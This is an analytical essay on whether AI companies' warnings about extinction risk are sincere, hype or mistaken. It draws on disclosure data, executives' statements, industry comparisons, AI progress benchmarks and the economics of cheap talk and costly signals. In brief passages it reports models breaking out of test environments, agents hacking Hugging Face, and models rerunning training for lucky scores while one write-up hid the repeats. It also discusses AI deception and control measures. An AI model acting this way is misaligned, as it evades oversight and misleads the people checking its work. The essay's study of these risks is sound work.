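| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
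| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception or self-copying) | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% |

The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose AI, among them Meta, Alibaba and Google's parent company, Alphabet. They acknowledged an average of 8.1 of the 24 risks, more than any other group, compared with 2.9 for the top 100 as a whole. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, and no other company in the top 100 did.

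Saeri and colleagues compared the documents with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts. They found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. Companies were also no more likely to acknowledge the risks that the experts thought companies were most responsible for addressing.

Most large companies that build general-purpose AI don't mention misalignment, even in documents that list other dangers. Companies that warn loudly about losing control of AI are therefore unusual. If such warnings were an obvious way to make money, more companies would probably give them.

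The review can't show what any company believes. A company may know about a risk and keep quiet, or mention one for appearances and do nothing about it. A mining company that says nothing about misalignment isn't playing it down, since it has no particular reason to bring it up. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because their shares were not publicly traded, so the review provides no direct evidence about the companies that critics accuse of hype. The researchers also gathered most of the documents in January and February 2026, before AI models broke out of their testing environments that summer.

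### Altman's changing statements

Lovely also argued that Altman had grown more cheerful as OpenAI grew richer. In early 2023 Altman still said that the worst case could be "lights out" for humanity, and that May he signed the extinction statement. In November he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In September 2024 he published an essay called *The Intelligence Age* that didn't mention extinction and specified only one downside, disruption to jobs.

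Lovely saw a milder version of the same change in Amodei, who in October 2024 published a 14,000-word essay about how well AI could turn out, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely thought both men had come under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, and that fear of regulation probably mattered most. But he acknowledged that they might have changed their minds as they watched AI develop.

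For a while, Altman's later statements supported this account. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", though he added that the safety problems still needed solving. But on a podcast the same year, he compared developing AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and imagined scientists looking at their creation and asking what they had done.

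In 2026 Altman began warning about AI again. He said it was advancing faster than he had expected, which he found "stressful and anxiety-inducing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. In April, after a man threw a petrol bomb at his house, he wrote that fear of AI was "justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, found this request hollow because Altman had spent a decade warning about AI himself. In July Altman said that the world was now "in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses people, but that this did not mean the end of the world, Fortune (2026) reported.

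By September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing, he was telling Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that progress on safety would set the company's pace. The Washington Times (2026) quoted him as saying dealing with the risks "could go very wrong". OpenAI also changed its policy. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules that would apply only to the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems. He also endorsed four California bills, and said the recent jump in AI's capabilities had led the company to reconsider some it had not previously supported.

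OpenAI was far richer in September 2026 than in September 2024, and its executives' warnings were much more alarming, so wealth can't have silenced them, or at least not for long. The State of AI predicted in June that companies preparing to sell shares would quietly stop talking about extinction, but within three months they were talking about it more.

The swings in Altman's public warnings are hard to explain. If he warns people in order to raise money, it is hard to see why he stopped in 2024, when OpenAI needed vast amounts of it. But sincere fear throughout would not easily explain why he left extinction out of a major essay on the future of AI. Perhaps he has always thought the danger real but uncertain, and talks about it more when recent events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, make it hard to avoid. He would then be more or less sincere, but how worried he sounds at any given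 moment would be a poor guide to how dangerous AI is.

### How tobacco and oil companies treated known hazards

Much of the case for sincerity rests on the fact that companies usually play down hazards they discover in their own products. Tobacco executives met in December 1953, and in January 1954 they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 American newspapers, saying that they believed their products were not injurious to health and promising to pay for research.

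Tobacco companies' private views differed from their public ones. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in 2006 that the leading companies had deceived the public for decades.

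Exxon offers a more precise comparison, because its scientists' forecasts can be checked against the temperatures that followed. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) did this for forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003, in both internal documents and published papers. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of comparison, a record about as good as that of independent scientists. The average forecast was for warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. Yet in 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as the product of unproven models or sheer speculation.

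In both industries, people inside the companies were more worried than the companies admitted. For the AI warnings to be hype, AI companies would have to be less worried than they sound. Nobody has produced an internal document in which an AI executive privately dismisses the danger. That is some evidence of sincerity, since Musk's lawsuit made much of OpenAI's early correspondence public. But most of those emails are from before 2019, when OpenAI had no product that the public used, and no comparable set of documents has come out about the warnings of 2023 or 2026.

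The tobacco and oil cases are also famous because the companies hid the truth and lawyers, journalists and historians later found the documents. A company that exaggerated the danger of its own product would be much less likely to end up in court, so the well-known cases may make denial look more common than it is. It is also much easier for a company to admit that a future product might be deadly than to admit that today's is. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported that Hubinger fears superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. METR, an evaluation group that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, tentatively agreed with him that the risk from present models is low.

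### Whether the public warnings are too mild

Coxon claims that executives moderate their phrasing for the press. If he is right, AI companies are a little like Exxon in being more frightened than they let on. He named nobody, so outsiders can't check the claim directly, but there are signs of it in public. Altman told Axios, "I don't want to go too doomer here," just before he addressed an international summit in September. On stage he described OpenAI as "pragmatic centrists" who wanted to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism.

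Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, was much blunter when he joined its board and safety committee a week later. If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and most people could then die, according to Axios.

Pachocki's essay provides another hint. He describes a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw the first results that convinced them of the promise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of thought before they answer. The two men stayed at the office, trying to absorb that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetimes and "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this". Over the following two years, Altman's public tone became more optimistic. Pachocki was writing three years later and may remember the night as more solemn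 than it was, but if his account is right, OpenAI's leading scientists were more shaken in 2023 than its chief executive's essays suggested.

A gap of this kind can have innocent explanations. People exaggerate to friends as well as understate to reporters, and a careful speaker might leave out a frightening claim in public because it is too speculative to defend. The gap has also narrowed, because Hubinger has said publicly that AI could kill everyone, and Pachocki has said publicly that nobody was prepared.

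Coxon complains that the warnings understate what the speakers believe, while Soares complains that they understate the danger itself. Private emails could prove Coxon right but not Soares, because a frightened executive may be wrong about the danger. Exxon's files were so damning because the forecasts in them came true, whereas forecasts about superintelligence can't yet be checked against events.

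### Sincere belief and self-interest

The best reply to the case for sincerity is that people can reach the conclusion they wanted and honestly think the evidence led them there, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In the May 2015 email, Altman went straight from thinking that nobody could stop AI to thinking that, in that case, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He may have believed every word, but the fear gave him a reason to start a company, and a person who wanted to build AI anyway would have found it very convenient to believe.

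Coxon, the best-known witness to the sincerity of AI researchers, describes the same reasoning at Anthropic. Its staff, he wrote, expect everyone else to act irresponsibly and conclude that they "must do it themselves, despite the risk". He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. This motivated reasoning mainly distorts the step from "this is dangerous" to "so we should build it". It doesn't make the fear of AI false or insincere, so listeners can accept that Anthropic's researchers are frightened and still distrust their conclusion that Anthropic must keep building AI.

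People can sincerely believe a warning and still choose when to make it. The Decoder reported that in June 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that they delay a public letter calling for AI regulation until their laboratory was under way. Altman could then present the letter as the result of his own work on AI, with words such as "now that we are doing this". Musk agreed. Altman may well have wanted the regulation, but he also wanted the letter to appear when it would make the new laboratory look responsible.

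In a September 2026 interview with Axios, Altman warned that people were "sailing in unknown waters" and that great caution was necessary. In the same interview he promised that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". At a preview for important customers of Astra, a model OpenAI was about to release, he said he expected it to be the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters". Both a safety campaigner and an investor could have believed him, and his statements would have given the investor a reason to buy.

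## The case that the fear is sincere but mistaken

AI researchers may sincerely believe their warnings and still have misjudged the danger. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor have developed this view in the most detail. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people can keep control of AI without a technical breakthrough or drastic new policies.

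### AI as normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. It predicts that AI will change the world over decades, because people must turn each new method into a product and organisations must then change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

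Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps. A capable AI system must first gain power, meaning the ability to change the world around it, and then use that power against people. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step, using familiar engineering precautions such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs.

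In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips consumes the whole world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system that took orders so literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it.

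"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. A 10% estimate for nuclear war is different, because more observation probably won't resolve it. The distinction is useful, but it gives no reason to think the risk from AI is small. A speculative risk can turn out to be real, and astronomers did not ignore the asteroid while waiting for better data.

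Their argument is weakest where it assumes that the danger comes mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The AI models that broke into real computer systems in 2026 did so during testing, before anyone had decided to trust them with anything important. The blogger oliviahelens objects more generally, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this wouldn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

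Narayanan has since qualified the argument. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that the framework holds "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, though he wasn't very worried about that. In September he wrote that full self-improvement, without people involved, is where human control over AI "can break", and that regulating it would be better than regulating how much computing power a company uses. This brings him much closer to the people he disagrees with, who also think such a process would be dangerous. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether it is near and how much it would change.

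### How honest people could share a mistaken fear

Some people work on AI because they fear it. Suppose that one AI researcher in ten sees a serious risk of extinction, and that these researchers are nine times as likely as the others to join a certain company. Half of the company's researchers will then see a serious risk, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. These numbers are only illustrative, but a company founded to make AI safe will attract people who think it is unsafe. Resignations may reduce their share of the staff, since people who come to find the danger intolerable may leave, as Coxon did.

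Once they are inside, they work with people who start from the same ideas. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, setting off an "intelligence explosion". According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the institute that Soares now runs, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". The introduction to Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) says belief in such a take-off is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety campaigners. Many of them may have got the idea from the same few writers.

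Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI researchers have a history of herding around popular ideas, and that for decades they neglected neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. The example is awkward for sceptics, though, because the small group that believed in neural networks, including Hinton, was right.

*The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter by Andrew Ng in his newsletter The Batch, describes how alarm about AI can grow. Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, starts with selfish motives, such as attracting investors and burdening competitors with regulation, but he also describes how an honest person could become alarmist. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives attention and praise, and makes a stronger one. After a while, the wish to stay consistent with earlier statements keeps them going. Ng says he has seen this happen to people, but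 he doesn't name them. He strongly supports open-source AI, which some proposed safety rules would restrict. He also concedes that anyone's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about the merits of particular policies.

The science writer Philip Ball thinks something similar has happened to the whole industry. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), he accuses technology companies of cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. They did it so well, he writes, that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves", and the danger of AI becomes further proof of their genius. This is a plausible explanation of why journalists defer to AI researchers. Ball complains that when Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the interviewer could only express shock. The myth is a less plausible origin for the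 fear itself, since Ball mentions earlier warnings by Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, neither of whom was selling AI.

The last proposed mistake is to treat intelligence as a single power and assume that whatever has the most of it ends up in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people became powerful through tools and accumulated knowledge, with little change in their biology, and that AI is another such tool. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for years, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 article for Scientific American that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine wouldn't acquire the same drive just by being intelligent.

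LeCun's argument works well against the fear of science-fiction robots, but not against the fear in Altman's 2015 essay, which is of an indifferent machine with no wish to dominate anyone. To answer that second fear, LeCun would also have to show that developers can reliably choose an AI system's goals, or that they can stop the system if they choose badly.

### How fast AI is improving

Someone who thinks the fear is mistaken has time to wait for better evidence if AI improves slowly. The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is METR's "time horizon". METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model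 itself may not work for that long.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks whose answers testers can check.

Independent reanalyses support the trend more than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon between about 12 and 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks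 and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's models are well past the 2-to-30-minute range, so this might be a reason to discount only the early growth.

A better objection from sceptics is that the tasks are unlike most real work. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in those two areas. METR also tried tasks that require judgement. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even there, models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above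 the bar" in a year.

The gap also appears inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees. So although AI is improving very fast at some things, someone who looks only at time horizons will overestimate how much of a researcher's job it can do.

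### Whether AI can drive its own improvement

Epoch AI tested self-improvement more directly in October 2026. It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training a model (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. The benchmark to beat was a technique in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither of the two had seen.

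Neither came close: Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch allowed for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably learned of the paper in training still couldn't fully match its results, so they had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

The test measures whether AI can do a research project from start to finish, which is much closer to self-improvement than writing code is. But it covers only one invention, and it compares AI with a human project that had succeeded. Many human teams with the same budget would presumably have failed too. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

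The result should reassure people more about the speed of self-improvement than about control. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their working notes show they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. Epoch couldn't tell whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, the researchers had to check everything the models told them.

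AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. In a small METR trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that its AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

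Even a doubled pace need not lead to an explosion. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI. The loop speeds up only if each round makes the next one faster, even without extra computing power. It could stall because researchers, human or artificial, have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Davidson thinks the evidence strongly suggests that AI will automate AI research sooner than he expected, but only moderately supports an explosion. Narayanan expects a different bottleneck, which is that people will still have to do the work that falls between tasks, because nobody can specify it well enough to hand over.

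The sceptics' premise has therefore held up only in part. AI can't yet improve itself without people, but it already seems to help them improve it quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods advanced very fast, because products and institutions change slowly. That may well be true of AI's effects on the economy, but it's less reassuring about an AI system that escapes from a laboratory, since it wouldn't have to wait for customers to adopt it.

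### What the psychology can and can't show

Explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. A doctor may have studied cancer because a parent died of it, and still be right about a patient's tumour. The explanations from selection and status reduce the weight of insiders' opinions, so they matter most to someone who fears AI only because its makers do. They don't weaken the argument that a capable system with the wrong goal would be hard to stop, because anyone can examine that argument without knowing who first proposed it.

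The same psychology can make people complacent. Someone who finds the danger absurd can build AI with a clear conscience, so selection should also bring optimists into the industry. Ng and LeCun have publicly dismissed the danger for years, and consistency bias could make it as hard for them to change their minds as for Hubinger. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) classify the sceptics' arguments by the mistake they see in each, such as assuming that a distant danger needs no preparation. Yampolskiy is almost certain of doom himself, so, like Ng, he is not a neutral judge of the other side.

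### What would tell the sides apart

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Others can test both predictions, and the table lists them with other observations that would favour one side or the other.

| What to watch | If the fear is mistaken | If the fear is justified |
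|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and persuasion | Trained people keep up with AI | AI clearly beats them |
| Inventing training methods | Models still need people for ideas and checking | Models match new human methods unaided |
| Progress with a fixed amount of computing power | It slows as experiments become the bottleneck | It keeps accelerating |
| Work that is hard to grade | AI stays well behind its level in coding | AI catches up |
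| Misbehaviour by more capable models | Ordinary precautions catch and contain it | Developers discover it late or can't contain it |

How often AI models misbehave is the most direct test of the fear of losing control, since a model could be very good at research and still obey its developers. It's also the hardest test to interpret, because if developers find less misbehaviour in future models, those models may be better behaved or better at hiding it. Developers will need ways to examine the models' internals to tell which.

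## How much a warning from an interested party should count

Better evidence about AI systems may take years. Until then, most people have to rely partly on what AI companies tell them, and must decide how far a warning should change their minds. Economists, political scientists, philosophers and lawyers have studied how to treat information from someone who has a stake in the matter. Much of their advice amounts to comparing how likely the speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real with how likely they would be to give it if it were not.

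### A worked example

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, uses it like this:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger from AI is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a company would warn with probability 0.5 if the danger were serious and 0.1 if it were not. A warning is then five times as likely if the danger is serious, so hearing one raises the odds to 5 to 9, or about 36%. Now suppose that warnings help to sell AI, so the company would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were serious and 0.6 if it were not. A warning is then only 1.33 times as likely if the danger is serious, and hearing one raises the listener's estimate only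 to about 13%. The table adds two other cases and shows what the listener should think if the company stays silent.

| Assumption | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Ratio | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings are costly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 36% | 6% |
| Warnings sell | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 13% | 5% |
| The company warns equally often either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
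| Real danger makes companies go quiet | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5% | 16% |

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody can measure them for AI companies, because nobody yet knows whether the danger is real. Rough estimates are easier to make for reactor builders, aircraft makers and drug companies, because many of their hazards are now known.

The figures for silence follow from a rule that the economist Robin Hanson applies to car advertisements in *Calibrate Your Ad Response*. He argues that anyone who expects an advertisement to improve their opinion of a car is biased, and that a viewer who thinks better of a company for advertising must think worse of a company that doesn't. If warnings help sales, silence is more informative than a warning, because it is surprising for a company to pass up an effective advertisement.

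In the last row, a warning makes the listener less worried. Some voters similarly like a candidate more after hearing something bad about them, and *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) shows that this can be rational if they suspect that the source is biased. Becoming less worried after an AI company's warning would be rational if lawyers silenced the companies that found real dangers while the others advertised imaginary ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed the break-outs of July 2026, so AI companies don't always keep quiet about real incidents.

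A motive to warn usually pulls the ratio towards 1, which moves the listener's estimate back towards 10%, not towards zero. Someone who concludes that AI must be safe because Anthropic profits from fear has gone too far. The motive weakens Anthropic's testimony but doesn't affect whatever evidence justified the original 10%.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. They found that the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

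A version of their best-known example shows why. Suppose the danger could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the public wants its precautions to match the danger. A company wants them 0.1 higher. If the public believed exact figures, the company would always add 0.1, so the public can't believe exact figures. But it can still believe two vague messages, "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it.

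The public responds to each message with precautions at the midpoint of the range of danger that message covers, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the danger is 0.3, the company wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. If the danger is lower, the company prefers the response to "low", and if it is higher, the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted precautions to exceed the danger by 0.25 or more, rather than by 0.1, no message would be credible.

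The 2023 extinction statement conveyed that its signatories thought the risk was high enough to deserve attention, but not how high. Listeners may learn little more from an interested party's p(doom) figure than whether that party thinks the risk is high or low, even though the figure seems much more precise.

Cheap talk can convey more when the interests of the speaker and the listener overlap more. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who wants the same thing as the listener can credibly tell the whole truth, but talk is worthless if one person's gain is always the other's loss. AI executives and the public both want to survive, which leaves some room for honest talk about extinction. Their interests overlap less on who should be allowed to build AI.

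Many real statements fall somewhere between cheap talk, which nobody can verify, and proof, which a speaker can withhold but not fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, describes these as two ends of a continuum. A company's report that its model broke into a named company's computers is close to the verifiable end, because the victim can contradict it. A prediction about superintelligence is much closer to cheap talk.

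### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe what it conveys. The classic example is the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* summarises it as talented workers' attempt to signal their talents to employers. In Spence's simplest version, some workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and a unit of education costs the more productive workers 0.5 and the others 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers pay 0.75 for their education and keep 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would earn without it. The others would pay 1.5 and keep only 0.5, so they go without. Employers can then tell who is more productive by looking at education, even if nobody learns anything useful from it.

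The signal works because the act burdens one group more than the other. GreaterWrong's *Signaling* quotes a definition of a signal as an action that is "more likely or less costly if the information is true", and this wording makes the connection with likelihood ratios clear.

An AI company might back up its warning by delaying a model. Suppose the delay would cost $1 billion in sales and earn goodwill worth $600 million. A company that thought the danger imaginary would lose $400 million by delaying, so it wouldn't. A company that believed in the danger might also value the reduction in risk at $500 million, so it would come out $100 million ahead and would delay. Outsiders could then tell which company was sincere. But if the goodwill were worth $1.2 billion, both companies would delay, and outsiders couldn't tell which was sincere. Even a large sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of sincerity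 if the reward for making it is larger.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied the idea to AI. They wrote it for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They count a statement or action as a costly signal if the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price for failing to follow through. This is looser than Spence's idea, because a public promise may cost nothing until somebody notices that the company has broken it. They describe four mechanisms, which Kai Quek also distinguishes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

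- Tying hands means making a public commitment that it would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, such as the cost of large testing facilities.
- Instalment costs continue into the future, as they would for a company that accepted long-term verification of its AI systems.
- Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender may recover them later. Investment in models that people can interpret more easily is an example.

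Imbrie and colleagues compared how OpenAI and Anthropic behaved. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers interested in those risks received it well, but it did less to show that OpenAI was committed to safety, because it was overshadowed by the rush among competitors that ChatGPT's launch had set off four months earlier. Google, for example, had created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. Anthropic, meanwhile, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. Imbrie and colleagues thought this made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, because the company gave up possible revenue and avoided encouraging the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT had prompted.

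Toner was on OpenAI's board when she helped write this comparison, and Altman was reportedly unhappy about it. Her position makes the comparison somewhat more believable, since a board member would normally prefer to praise her own company. But outsiders couldn't see how much revenue Anthropic had given up, and a reputation for caution may have made up for some of the loss. Lazzaro (2024) wrote in Fortune that growing distrust of Altman and OpenAI might be helping competitors such as Anthropic attract researchers.

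CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* concedes that signals can be noisy and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds that a signal's meaning can change as people respond to bad incentives. If companies learn that a well-publicised delay wins praise, later delays will be weaker evidence than Anthropic's was. Giving up a line of work altogether, as some biologists did with mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), is harder to fake.

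Even a perfect signal shows only that the speaker is sincere. Suppose a company's sacrifice proves that its researchers believe in the danger. If people who fear AI are especially likely to work there, the chance that the researchers would believe this might be 90% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't. Their belief is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so a listener who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should raise that estimate to only about 14%. On these numbers, settling whether the companies are sincere would barely change how worried anyone should be, though their critics and defenders spend much of their time arguing about it.

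### Statements against interest

American courts face a similar problem with hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. They normally exclude it, but Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a statement by someone who is unavailable to testify if it was so damaging to their finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

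The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). After police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car, Harris admitted his own part but said the drugs belonged to Fredel Williamson. The court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker, because people often mix falsehood with truth and a true confession can make the rest seem believable.

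The same distinction helps in judging AI companies' warnings, which often combine an admission with a proposal. Amodei arguably damaged his company when he wrote in June 2026 that serious risks from autonomous AI might be close, but not when he promoted a law that Anthropic had drafted. A reader can give his admission extra weight without doing the same for his support of the law.

Critics dispute that general warnings go against a company's interest, so it is often unclear whether they do. Narrower admissions are easier to judge. For example, Hubinger's statement that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence is hard to see as promotion for the company.

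An adviser's known bias can make their advice more useful. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert found that, under some conditions, it makes sense for a rational decision maker relying on imperfect advice to consult a biased source. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the argument to foreign policy: if an adviser who nearly always supports a certain kind of plan opposes one, the leader learns that something is badly wrong with it. A neutral adviser's objection would be less surprising.

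Suppose that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who plays the danger down, would warn of catastrophe with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.01 if it weren't. A warning from him would then be 30 times as likely if the danger were real, so it would raise the estimate from 10% to about 77%. His reassurance would lower it only to about 7%, because he would probably give it even if the danger were real.

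A government that wants advice on AI often has to choose between university scientists, who may know less about the newest systems, and company researchers, who know more but have a stake in what it decides. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a similar choice between a loyal adviser and a better-informed but more biased one. In the model, as the informed adviser's bias grows, a leader may at first do best to stop consulting the loyal adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader should replace the informed adviser.

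### When interested parties compete

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied speakers who provide verifiable information. A sophisticated listener who knows what the speaker wants can assume the worst about anything the speaker withholds. For example, a drug company that wants approval will publish its good results, so a regulator can suspect that missing results are bad. The company then has a reason to publish mediocre results too, to show that they aren't worse. Such a listener may not need to hear from competing speakers.

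For AI, it is hard to say what "the worst" would be. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from METR's assessment of its research. Someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger will guess that the missing evidence shows slower progress, while someone who thinks it plays down the danger will guess that it shows faster progress. Anthropic may also just want to keep secrets from its competitors. A suspicious listener has to know whether the speaker tends to exaggerate or understate the danger, and people who have followed Anthropic for years disagree about that.

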